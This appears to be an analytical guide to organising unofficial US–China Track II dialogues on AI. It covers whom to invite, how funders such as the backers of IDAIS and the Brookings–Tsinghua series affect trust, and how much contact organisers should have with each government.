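IDAIS relies on the standing of its scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Its policy members include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

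The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue needs people who understand how armed forces make decisions. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings Institution transcript of a public discussion, Chris Meserole says he and his colleagues started the dialogue because they worried that an arms race and poor communication could lead to a conflict neither country wanted. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in wargaming, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, says the participants' mix of backgrounds helped him see how a conflict involving AI might unfold.

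In the National Committee's digital economy dialogue, most of the Chinese members work at universities or institutes, while most of the Americans come from business. Listed posts can also hide a person's standing. Dennis Blair, who led the American side, is listed as a visiting professor, although he is a retired admiral and a former director of national intelligence. An organizer should therefore ask for a short biography of each participant.

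A few people appear in more than one series. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, co-chaired a session of the Brookings dialogue in Munich in February 2025 and joined the National Committee's Chinese delegation in October. Fu Ying spoke at the same Munich meeting. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who has signed two IDAIS statements, led its dinner discussion. Such people can carry ideas from one dialogue to another, but an organizer who invites them to a new series gains experienced participants and few new contacts in China.

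### Are there too few technical and industry participants?

*More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) argues that Track II dialogues on AI can narrow to geopolitics and national security because most participants are foreign-policy and military professionals. Scientists and industry experts know how the technology works and can identify problems early. Collaboration between scientists can also make a dialogue less political, and AI companies have a large influence on what happens next.

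Xu and Sun give no figures. Their criticism doesn't fit IDAIS, which had already met twice by then and where scientists are the largest group. It fits the security dialogues better, and Sun works at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which co-hosts the best known of them. That dialogue has since given at least one company representative a prominent role. Michael Sellitto, a policy director at Anthropic, chaired a session in Munich on levels of AI risk, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, co-chaired another.

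The digital economy dialogue supports the criticism more strongly. None of its 24 members lists a post at a leading developer of AI models. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), the participants themselves recommend bringing AI companies and telecommunications operators into dialogues. They also want a separate dialogue on loss of control, made up of leading AI laboratories and safety experts.

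Another reason Guest and colleagues favor mainly technical participants is that technical questions often have clearer answers than political ones, so rivals can work on them together and form habits that help when they turn to policy. The evidence is modest. Paul Berg, the main organizer of the Asilomar conference, thought the scientists there were more engaged because they found technical discussions especially interesting.

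Company staff may know things that professors don't, such as what a safety team can realistically check before a release. But Guest and colleagues suspect that people who build AI may be inclined to dwell on its potential. Employers may also worry about leaks, and travel restrictions on AI experts can prevent some from attending. Even a participant who speaks in a personal capacity may be reluctant to criticize a safety practice that their own company follows.

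Company participation can be uneven. Five of the six IDAIS signers from companies and investment firms are Chinese, including the chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The only Western one is Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who is also a professor at New York University. Signatures understate attendance if companies let their staff take part but not sign. Still, an organizer who hopes to compare safety practices needs people from companies on both sides. Otherwise, one group will describe its own work while the other relies on what it has read.

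### Choosing the two delegations

In talks between governments, the organizer usually invites a government or department, which then decides whom to send. Unofficial hosts can choose individuals, but few know the other country well enough to choose for both sides. An American organizer who picked the Chinese delegation might favor people who speak good English and already attend Western conferences. Guest and colleagues warn that selecting for fluency can exclude otherwise promising participants.

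Brookings and CISS each refer to their own team, which suggests that each host selects its own members. A sensible procedure is for the hosts to agree on criteria, draft separate lists and exchange them early. Each can then ask the other to add missing expertise, such as someone who has investigated an AI accident, without naming a person. They should also agree on how many people each side will send. The digital economy dialogue had 16 Chinese members and 8 American members, so giving every member equal time would have given the Chinese side two-thirds of the discussion.

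#### Hawks and doves

Hawks, people who favor a hard line toward the other country, can make a dialogue more useful. The USIP handbook says that an organizer cannot change the attitudes of a group's more extreme members by talking only to moderates. Guest and colleagues add that a delegation of only doves may lose influence with hawkish audiences at home. Including hawks does less to preserve that influence if attendance is secret, but they can still warn the group which proposals their allies would reject.

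The handbook excludes people with no interest in peace, because they are likely to disrupt the meeting. In an AI dialogue, the equivalent test is whether someone wants to reduce the danger on the agenda. An American who supports strict chip controls but worries about AI agents escaping their developers may be a much better participant than a colleague who has milder views on chips but thinks the danger is imaginary.

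#### Rank and age

Matching participants by title is difficult because the two systems distribute influence differently. Chinese institutes are generally closer to the state, so a dean in Beijing may have more access to government than a dean in California. At the Munich meeting, Fu Ying and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, both gave speeches, while specialists chaired the working sessions. This is a good division of labor because it respects rank in the speeches, where people notice it most, and puts specialists in charge of the sessions that need their expertise. Guest and colleagues also want participants to understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise someone may feel deceived when a counterpart's organization does the opposite of what that counterpart advised.

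Younger people often know the latest research firsthand, and a series will eventually need them to replace its founders. Kelman warned that a new generation of mid-level leaders would have to rediscover much of what his earlier participants had learned. IDAIS has included a doctoral student from ETH Zurich, who signed two of its statements. CISS fellow Dong Ting entered the Brookings dialogue in 2023 through the working group on terminology. A working group is a good place for newcomers to start, since they can earn the others' respect by doing useful work before having to speak in front of former ministers.

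#### An illustration

For the loss-of-control agenda sketched in the previous section, a delegation of 15 might contain:

- five scientists who test advanced models or study their behavior;
- three company employees responsible for safety or security;
- two engineers who have handled serious cyber incidents;
- three former officials or government advisers, at least one of them known as a hawk;
- two early-career researchers who would help draft the results.

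The scientists would lead the discussion of evidence that developers are losing control of their AI systems, and the company employees could explain what access they can give an outside tester. The incident engineers and former officials would be most useful in discussing what governments should tell each other in the first 72 hours after an incident. For a dialogue on military accidents, the organizer would replace several of the scientists with retired officers and weapons testers.

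### Participants from third countries

Guest and colleagues think that including other countries generally helps. AI expertise exists well beyond the United States and China, and some governments distrust meetings that only great powers attend. A wider group may also make participants less likely to see every point as a gain for one rival and a loss for the other. It also makes the meeting look less like private dealing with an adversary to people in the participants' own countries.

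Inviting people from other countries makes agreement harder and can shift the balance between the rivals. Guest and colleagues found that seven of the top ten countries in a ranking of AI research output are clear US allies. The other three are the United States, China and India. An organizer who simply invited the best-known foreign experts could therefore leave Chinese participants feeling outnumbered. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from neutral or China-aligned countries instead, though these people may have less relevant expertise.

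The third IDAIS meeting, in Venice, was more balanced than this might suggest. Excluding organizers' staff and two people without listed affiliations, 12 signers came from China, six from the United States, four from Canada, Britain and Germany, and four from Singapore, Switzerland and Ireland, which have no military alliance with the United States. One of the signers from Singapore was a senior executive at a government agency, so a third-country guest can bring a Track II meeting close to Track 1.5 even when neither rival sends an official.

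Brookings and CISS chose to keep their dialogue bilateral. Meserole told the Brookings audience that norms against nuclear proliferation had developed first between the two leading powers and then spread, and that his group hoped for the same with AI. A bilateral format suits military questions, which participants may not want to discuss before a large audience. The case for including other countries is stronger for work on testing standards, which companies in many countries would have to follow. Even the bilateral digital economy dialogue recommends inviting Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme AI risks.

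### How many people should return?

Before each new meeting in a series, the organizer has to decide how many participants to replace. According to Guest and colleagues, returning participants know the rules and can build stronger relationships, while new ones create more connections and may bring expertise that the group lacks.

When both delegations replace members, the dialogue loses a larger share of its cross-national relationships than of its people. Two delegations of 15 make 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of people from different countries. If each side replaces five people, a third of its members, only 10 × 10 = 100 of those pairs (44 percent) meet again, and the other 125 pairs at the next meeting are new.

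| Members replaced on each side | Pairs meeting again | Newcomer with returning member | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 144 | 72 | 9 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

Two members from opposite sides who have met before can resume an argument where they left it, discuss a sensitive draft, or telephone each other when something goes wrong. A returning member can teach a newcomer from the other side how the group works, and the newcomer can question ideas that everyone else has stopped questioning. Pairs of newcomers widen the network most, but neither person knows the group's habits. If each side replaces five of its fifteen members, only one in nine cross-side pairs will be two newcomers. If each side replaces ten, almost half will be, and the organizer will be close to starting over.

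If each side has 15 members and only one side replaces five, 150 pairs of American and Chinese members meet again and 75 are new. The American side could therefore change members one year and the Chinese side the next.

IDAIS has kept a small core of signatories while many of the others have changed. Of the 20 people who signed its first statement, 12 signed the second. Eleven people signed all three, including three from the organizing bodies. The other eight are split evenly between Chinese and Western institutions, so there are 16 Chinese-Western pairs in which both people signed all three statements.

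CISS draws its delegates from a pool. Xiao told the Brookings audience that nearly 30 Chinese experts contribute to the project, although they cannot all attend every round, and that they hold their own meetings between rounds. Kahl describes the teams as "consistent". A pool lets the host bring in a specialist for one agenda while staying in touch with the person who gives up the seat. It also takes more work, since somebody has to brief the experts who missed a round before they next attend.

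## Who pays, and how does the money affect trust?

Private donors pay for the two best-documented AI dialogues, the Brookings–Tsinghua series and IDAIS. This lets experts meet without asking either government for funding. But a funder has some say over whether a series continues and which topics it covers, and participants who distrust the funder may come to distrust the meetings.

### What the money has to cover

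Travel is the most obvious expense. Brookings and CISS have often met in neutral countries, so both delegations need flights and hotels, and the hosts need meeting rooms and interpreters. Longer meetings cost more. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reports that the first three rounds of that dialogue lasted a day each. IDAIS met for three days in both Venice and London. An online round, like the one Brookings and CISS held in October 2020, avoids travel costs but still requires preparation.

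Work between meetings is easier to leave out of a grant application. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026, so someone was still drafting and editing definitions long after the first edition. In the acknowledgements, Brookings thanks a coordinator and three editorial staff, among others. A dialogue may also need research papers and scenarios.

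### Who could pay

Every possible payer gives somebody grounds for suspicion. The table shows what each could control, whether or not it would choose to.

| Payer | Suspicion it raises | Control it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | It is promoting its own view of AI or of relations between the two countries | It can favor certain topics, or end the series by not renewing a grant |
| One rival's government | The meeting is official diplomacy or intelligence-gathering in disguise | It can press for certain participants, ask for reports, and withdraw when relations worsen |
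| AI company | It wants rules that suit its products, or access to the other country's officials | It can steer discussion away from its own practices |
| Host institution | Its guests owe it something | It controls the staff, the records and many of the invitations |
| Each side for itself | The richer side can send more people and prepare better | Either side can stop the series by ceasing to pay |

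A third country's government could fund the dialogue as a compromise, but its hospitality can create obligations too. Cross-border funding may also raise legal questions, such as whether US foreign-agent registration rules or China's law on overseas NGOs apply.

### Who funds the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In their 2024 article for Brookings, Hass and Kahl name two funders but give no amounts: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Minderoo's *Genie in a bottle* also says that the foundation supports the dialogue series and that Brookings and Tsinghua facilitate it.

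Both funders seem to have had a larger role at first. Fu Ying and John Allen helped lead the early rounds, and their 2020 article lists Berggruen and Minderoo among the organizers. The two funders had also worked with CISS before the dialogue began. The Berggruen Institute (2019) reports that all three supported the July 2019 World Peace Forum in Beijing, which paid particular attention to AI governance. Wang Qishan, then China's vice president, spoke at the opening. The first round of the dialogue was held in Beijing three months later.

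These contacts probably made it easier to start a dialogue with a Chinese university, but an American critic could cite them as evidence that the funders were too friendly with Beijing.

### Who funds IDAIS

IDAIS's funding has a fuller public record because three funders list their grants online. The figures below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

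| Funder | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn | $500,000 | 2024 | General support of IDAIS |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513, in two grants | Not given | The Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

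The grants total about $2.1 million, but dividing that by the number of meetings would not give a reliable cost per meeting. Open Philanthropy's money supports the Safe AI Forum's policy work in general, which may include much besides IDAIS. The other grants support the program as a whole, and there may be other donors. Tallinn gave $500,000 in 2024, when IDAIS met in Beijing and Venice, and Packard gave $300,000 in 2025, when it met in Shanghai. Judging roughly from these two grants, a series like this probably needs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, including staff.

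Partners may also contribute things that don't appear in any grant record. The Venice meeting took place in the Berggruen Institute's own building, the Casa dei Tre Oci, according to *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* by Nathan Gardels, who co-founded the institute. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, describes the meeting as a partnership between the institute and the Safe AI Forum, but does not say whether the institute also paid for flights or hotels. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host of the 2026 London meeting but names no funder.

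Before the Safe AI Forum left FAR.AI, it was a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning an established charity handled its money until it had its own charitable status. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has joined the new organization's board in a personal capacity. Fiscal sponsorship helps a new series start quickly, but it can make the money harder for outsiders to trace.

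### The other dialogues

Hosts do not always pay for a dialogue, so readers can infer little about its funding from who hosted it. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations convened the October 2025 round of its digital economy dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund, whose chairman, Xu Lin, led the Chinese delegation. The fund may have covered the Chinese side's costs, but its role as co-convener doesn't establish that.

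Alongside proposals on chips and AI, the participants called for more discussion of climate finance and renewable energy, and for joint research on green technology. A green investment fund would probably welcome the green proposals. The participants may well have made them anyway, but readers can judge that better if they know who paid.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell who pays for the China–Europe series that CISS runs with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, or for the military series that met in Thailand under an unnamed host.

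General-purpose foundations have supported similar meetings. In January 2020 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held two roundtables on AI and US–China relations in Beijing and one in Shanghai as part of work funded by a Rockefeller Foundation grant. The grant also helped the council prepare to open a new technology center.

### What Cyrus Eaton's money did to Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences accepted a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy industrialist whom Americans saw as biased toward communism. According to Guest and colleagues, who rely on the historian Paul Rubinson, this seems to have damaged the conferences' credibility in the United States. President Johnson's administration later avoided Pugwash because it feared accusations of dealing with communist stooges.

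Eaton's money wasn't the only cause of this suspicion. Soviet participants had close ties to their government, and some critics thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. But the money gave American opponents a way to dismiss the scientists without answering their arguments. According to Gardels, Pugwash still influenced several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

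In his handbook on Track II, Peter Jones discusses at length why non-partisan funding matters. Guest and colleagues apply his advice to AI and recommend foundations that have no strong ties to a political party and are not known for a particularly hawkish or dovish stance toward the other countries at the meeting. Otherwise some people may refuse to come, or their employers may stop them, and the side that feels slighted may ignore the results.

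This definition leaves out the donor's business interests and its views on AI, which an organizer should also check. Both are relevant to Tallinn's support for IDAIS. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes him as an AI safety advocate and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. A Chinese participant might reasonably want to know that before discussing rules that would apply to both American and Chinese developers.

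### Does private money keep a dialogue alive?

Yaqi Li, in a prize essay for China Focus, argues that private money has protected AI dialogues from politics but separated them from policymakers. Universities and independent organizations can hold these dialogues without a diplomatic agreement or a government budget. Li contrasts them with US–China cooperation on climate change, which depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank sharply when Donald Trump withdrew his support during his first term. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue survived a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of president.

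But Li is comparing unofficial AI dialogues with official climate diplomacy. Official talks on AI also lapsed, for two years after the Geneva meeting. A fairer test would be whether privately funded climate dialogues also survived. Brookings itself credits its series' survival to mutual interest, since both governments saw that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. Private money may have been necessary, but it would have achieved little if Chinese experts had no longer had a reason to come.

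Foundations can be unreliable too, and an organizer can't assume that a donor who paid for one meeting will pay for the next. Packard's grants to IDAIS each run for 12 months, and the second is half the size of the first. The committee behind Tallinn's grant does not take applications, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a separate process that does.

Li bases his claim about distance from policymakers partly on the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary. He considers its definitions more precise than the US government's, but there is no mechanism for bringing them into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. He thinks this is because two separate professional communities work on AI policy. Private philanthropy pays for Track II research, while the think tanks that shape policy in Washington depend on government contracts and defense-related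 donors.

This separation is only partial. Kahl was a senior Pentagon official before he led the American team. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to policy experts who included former heads of state. Ya-Qin Zhang, an IDAIS convener, says in the FAR.AI announcement that many governments, including China's, have drawn on IDAIS statements when making policy. He is describing his own project, and he doesn't identify a policy that changed.

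Access to policymakers seems to depend at least as much on who attends as on who pays. Still, when a government commissions a study, an official is usually waiting for the result, and private funding doesn't provide such a person. Li proposes designated contacts between Track II groups and the two countries' standards bodies. An organizer who wants such a contact should include the salary in the grant application.

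### Do AI safety funders tilt the agenda?

Nearly four-fifths of the $2.1 million comes from two funders with a declared interest in AI risk. Open Philanthropy lists its grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Tallinn and an adviser, Andrew Critch, wrote the priorities of the committee that supported IDAIS.

A donor can influence the agenda without giving instructions. If it funds scientists who already worry about losing control of AI, their dialogue will take place, while a dialogue about bias or unemployment may not. Outsiders may then mistake a statement from these scientists for the view of the whole field.

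The Venice statement also called for global funds for research on AI safety and verification, which would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. These funds would benefit safety scientists and causes that the donors already support.

IDAIS has several good answers to this objection. Its focus on extreme risks is public, so participants shouldn't expect a general conference on AI. Its best-known signers have reputations to protect and would gain little by endorsing something they thought was wrong. The London declaration dealt mainly with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, which already worried both governments. The Venice statement would require developers to prove that their most capable systems are safe before release. That would burden Anthropic, one of Tallinn's investments, though a skeptic could reply that large companies cope with such rules more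 easily than small ones.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has different funders and a different agenda, centered on military AI. China Daily's report on a January 2025 public discussion of the series quotes Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, as saying that AI "will never be as good as humans". His view is hard to reconcile with the expectation in the Venice statement that AI will surpass human intelligence.

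Donors may choose organizers whose plans they like, so the contrast between the two series doesn't show that donors dictate topics. Proof would require something like a letter in which a donor asked for a topic or objected to one. But even without such pressure, organizers are unlikely to hold a dialogue about a danger that interests no donor.

### Protecting a dialogue from its funders

Having several funders helps most when they have different views. Two foundations that both fear an AI catastrophe can protect a dialogue series if one grant ends, but having both does little to answer a charge of bias. Packard, which lists its 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance, broadens IDAIS's support somewhat. An organizer can also ask whether the next meeting could go ahead if the largest funder left. IDAIS would lose more than half its money in that case, according to the published figures.

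Organizers should disclose their funders before people accept an invitation. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to be open about why they took on the role, because participants who discover an unexpected motive later may lose trust in them. The same reasoning applies to money, so the invitation could state in both languages who is paying, how much, and on what conditions, which would let participants check with their employers. If a donor insists on anonymity, the organizer should decline the money, because a later revelation could harm participants who didn't know who was paying.

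Disclosure is often partial. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the donor, amount and purpose of each grant, but some of the people who vote on the grants are anonymous.

A written agreement should bar the funder from choosing participants, approving the agenda, receiving confidential notes or editing any statement. The organizer can still account for the money by reporting expenses, dates and attendance figures. Brookings attaches a notice to its publications that they represent only their authors' views, which is useful but doesn't cover what happens at a meeting. If a donor helps organize the dialogue, as Berggruen and Minderoo apparently did at first, the agreement should describe that role openly.

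Sharing costs equally makes it harder to portray one side as the other's client, but the hosts need to agree on what "equally" means. The National Committee's meeting in Beijing had 16 Chinese members and 8 Americans. If everyone cost the same and each side paid for its own members, the Chinese side would pay two-thirds of the bill. If the hosts split the bill in half, the American side would pay for its own eight members and four of the Chinese. In practice, the Americans probably cost more per person because they had a long flight. The simplest rule is for each side to pay for its own travel and for the hosts to split the cost of interpreters and rooms.

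Having each side pay its own share can also bring government money back in. CISS belongs to a public university, so its share might come from state funds even if private donors paid the American share. The hosts should disclose state money as they would any other funding. If one side's scientists can't afford to travel, a pooled fund with several donors could pay everyone's fares under the same rules.

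## What should governments be told?

Organizers should usually tell their own government that a dialogue is taking place, and give both governments the same account of it afterwards. Officials are likely to learn of the meeting anyway, and those who learn of it from someone else may disown it. But close contact with officials may lead the other side to treat the participants as envoys.

### Why secrecy rarely works

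A former senior US official who took part in the military-AI series that met in Thailand assumes that someone at every meeting is assigned to collect information on the Americans. The official told DefenseScoop that this was fine, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would get the group's ideas to Beijing faster. The official is only guessing about the Chinese side, but organizers should plan as if the guess were right. If Chinese participants report home and the Americans don't, the Chinese government will know more about the Americans' ideas than the US government does.

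Surprised officials can also damage a dialogue. George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, worried that Track II would confuse other countries about where the United States stood. More than once he had diplomats tell a foreign government that the US government did not endorse an initiative, as Peter Jones recounts in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Shultz came to see more value in such meetings after he left office. His foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes sponsoring a 2011 Stanford meeting of the Ottawa Dialogue, an unofficial India–Pakistan series that Jones runs.

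Many of Shultz's diplomats shared his earlier view. Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that they considered unofficial dialogues irrelevant or a nuisance, and that attitudes had changed little when the researcher Cynthia Chataway studied US officials almost twenty years later. Jones thinks officials distrust outside ideas partly because these can complicate their work and partly because they fear losing control of an issue. The Logan Act also gives Americans a legal reason not to act as unauthorized negotiators.

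Secrecy has sometimes been necessary. Influential Israelis and Palestinians first met in Track II settings when Israeli law still barred citizens from meeting anyone affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization. The AI dialogues need less secrecy, and Brookings and CISS publicize theirs. In To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy*, Jones describes Track II as neither secret nor public, which suits the AI dialogues better. The organizer can tell officials about a meeting without telling the press.

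### Degrees of contact

The table runs from the least contact to the most. An organizer can choose a different level for each meeting, as long as the other host knows which level it is.

| Contact with government | What the dialogue gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Officials cannot shape the agenda or the guest list | Officials have little reason to listen, and may disown the meeting if they discover it |
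| Courtesy notice of the date, hosts and topics | Officials can warn of a clash with official talks | The government can no longer deny knowing about the meeting |
| Briefing before and after | Participants learn which questions officials find hard, and officials hear the results | Participants may avoid ideas that officials disliked |
| Officials as observers | Officials hear the arguments for themselves | Participants speak less freely, and the government is harder to separate from the meeting |
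| Government request to float an idea | Someone in government is waiting for the answer | The other side may suspect that later ideas are official too |

A courtesy notice has the fewest drawbacks for what it provides. It should inform officials without asking for their approval, since asking encourages them to edit the agenda. If they object, the organizer can still decide whether the objection is sound.

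#### Briefing before and after

The American team in the Thailand series went further and discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before the May 2024 meeting. It was due to meet them again to discuss the results. The group hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, so it had good reason to seek the views of people who might use them. This account comes from participants who spoke to DefenseScoop before leaving for Thailand, so it doesn't cover what the Pentagon did with the results.

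Former officials can also brief old colleagues informally, "over a beer", as one participant put it. The same person claimed that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track II, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is a participant's view of his or her own work, but it describes a plausible way for briefings to have an effect. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for track II diplomacy* criticizes public arguments for these dialogues because they often mention "building trust" without explaining how trust changes what states do. An organizer can partly address this by naming the officials who will hear the results and the decision they have to make.

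Briefing officials before a dialogue is riskier than briefing them afterwards. If officials explain what they would accept, participants may propose only that. It is safer to ask officials which questions they cannot answer, and to decline any request to collect information about the other side.

#### Officials as observers

Inviting officials lets them hear an argument directly instead of relying on a participant's summary. Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), a Chinese-language report on its dialogue with Europeans, recommends including officials as observers so that the group's conclusions stay close to policy and are more likely to influence it.

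But an official who attends "in a personal capacity" still reports to a superior, and the other participants know this, so they may hesitate to criticize government policy in front of someone who helps make it. The hosts can reduce this reluctance by inviting observers only to a final session, after the experts have worked through the problem alone. They should offer both governments the same number of seats, because a lone American or Chinese observer would look like a supervisor.

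#### A government request to float an idea

Sarah Beran's account of the suspended US–China military talks is the clearest example of a government using Track II to test its ideas. She told KPBS that "we" floated ideas in unofficial dialogues before negotiating on them formally. "We" presumably means the Biden administration, since she worked at the White House at the time. The two governments could get some sense of how the other would react before either made a formal offer.

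Beran doesn't explain who presented the ideas or how the Chinese participants responded. If serving officials presented them, the meetings were closer to Track 1.5. Her account also doesn't prove that the test helped, since the two presidents might have restored military talks anyway. As the incoming president of the National Committee, she had a reason to speak well of such dialogues, but she was also in a position to know what her own government had tried.

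A dialogue that agrees to carry a government's ideas becomes more useful to that government, but once the Chinese side learns that some American ideas came from the White House, it may search every other American idea for a hidden official message. Shultz worried about this confusion. A participant who carries a government's idea should therefore not present it as a personal one. The participant could say that Washington might consider the idea, without promising that it would become policy.

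Writing in Canadian Government Executive, Jones draws a firmer line between back channels and Track II. He calls talks a back channel when governments send the participants and give them instructions, even if the meeting is private and far from any ministry. Track II participants have no instructions. By that test, an expert who raises an idea after talking with officials may still be doing Track II, but one who has orders to obtain an answer is not. An organizer who receives such orders should refuse them or tell the other host that the meeting is no longer Track II.

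### What deniability requires

Edelman told Brookings that governments keep "total deniability" over the outcome of a Track II dialogue. He compared this to a UN group of cybersecurity experts he took part in for years, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore.

A government can be briefed on the meeting and still disown its proposals, but it loses much more deniability if it asks participants to make them. Suppose American and Chinese experts propose that each country report an escaped AI system to the other within 72 hours. US officials who were briefed couldn't claim to know nothing about the proposal, but they could truthfully say that they neither wrote nor approved it. If they had asked an expert to suggest the 72-hour limit, that denial would be false.

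Deniability comes closest to what Edelman calls "total" when officials have had no part in shaping the ideas. Even then, it depends on what the other side believes. An American who left the Pentagon last year may speak only for herself, but Chinese listeners may reasonably wonder whether officials helped her prepare.

### Why the two sides have different access

Equal contact with the two governments is hard to arrange because the participants start with different ties to them. CISS reports that it takes research commissions from China's foreign, science and finance ministries, so officials may already be reading its staff's work before a dialogue begins. A commission doesn't prove that a ministry follows CISS's advice, and working for ministries may make the institute more cautious about disagreeing with them.

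Broader meetings in Beijing have a similar imbalance. The Chinese side at the US-China Political Dialogue there on 12 November 2026 included government agencies and local governments as well as think tanks and universities, according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). The Americans came from political parties, business and strategic-affairs circles. Global Times reported that in August, American delegates to the Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue met Wang Huning, China's top political adviser, the day before it opened. Few American think tanks could promise Chinese guests a meeting with an official that senior.

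American participants depend more on personal contacts, which can work well while the contacts last. The University of Ottawa describes many of the roughly 70 participants in the Ottawa Dialogue as former holders of power who "still have the ears of their successors", and Jones says the group tries to feed its ideas in quietly. In Washington, however, a new president replaces many senior officials at once. A former Biden official may have known all the important people in 2024 but very few of their replacements a year later.

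Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the official AI talks, reports that neither the channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 nor the State Department post that helped lead it survived the change of administration. Contacts can disappear even faster. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government body for testing advanced models, after four days in the job.

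An American organizer should include former officials from both parties and keep in touch with career staff, who are more likely to remain after an election. Somebody also has to keep a current list of contacts, because if only one participant knows whom to call, the dialogue loses that access when the participant leaves.

#### Which officials to brief

Even a well-connected organizer may struggle to find the right office. The Asia Society analysis describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. CAISI knows how to test models but cannot decide whether a company may release one. The president has authorized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue emerged, but Bessent has a small staff, and his department has not traditionally dealt with AI. In China, several ministries, regulators and security agencies have a stake in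 AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating the risks of advanced models.

For example, the Thailand meeting took place at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop mentions briefings only at the Pentagon, but officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva. The Track II team may have briefed them as well. If it didn't, those officials could have learned late that other Americans were discussing AI with Chinese experts in Thailand.

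For a session on testing models, an American host might brief CAISI because of its technical knowledge and the Treasury because of its role in the talks. For a session on military accidents, the host would need to brief the Pentagon and the State Department. The Chinese host is better placed to identify the equivalent offices in Beijing and should tell the American host which ones it has chosen.

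### The autonomy dilemma

The political scientist Herman Kraft described the underlying problem in 2000 as the "autonomy dilemma" of Track II. Close ties to government give participants information and influence, but make them less willing to criticize policy or suggest new ideas. Participants with weaker ties can think more freely, but officials can more easily ignore them.

Kraft's article in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (edited by Ball and Kwa, 2010) examines Southeast Asian institutes and the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a regional Track II network. The institutes had real influence. Their representatives met the region's foreign ministers every year from 1993, and their advice helped create an official security forum. But some members were government agencies and acted as government agencies would. In 1997 several institutes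 drafted a statement criticizing Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Other institutes objected that it would interfere in another country's affairs, and the group never issued it, although copies reached some foreign ministers.

CSCAP also made concessions to keep China involved. Beijing would join only if the network never discussed Taiwan and had no Taiwanese member committee. In 2009 China's representatives set conditions for Taiwanese scholars to attend the general conference, including a list of people approved in advance. Kraft concedes in a postscript that accommodation had benefits, since CSCAP's study groups were by then supplying material to the official forum's working groups. He thinks Track II might have to accept the dilemma.

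#### Does it fit the AI dialogues?

The dilemma Kraft described fits the Chinese side better than the American side. CISS works for ministries, which gives it the kind of connection he had in mind but may also make it less independent. American participants who have left government can usually criticize it, but they may have lost touch with the officials who would listen. An organizer may therefore need to encourage independent thinking among the Chinese participants and help the Americans rebuild official contacts.

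The Brookings–CISS group agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a principle that each government already had reasons to accept. Sheldon Simon found a similar pattern in CSCAP, where security specialists tended to limit their ideas to what they thought governments would accept. In this case, staying close to official thinking may have helped, because the two presidents endorsed the same principle later in 2024.

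The IDAIS scientists' Venice statement was bolder, calling for global safety research funds that would grow to a significant fraction of worldwide spending on AI research and development. Chinese scientists signed it too, so participants from a state-dominated system can support ambitious proposals. But a government may tolerate such a proposal because it has no intention of acting on it. The statement shows that the participants had some autonomy, but not how much influence they had.

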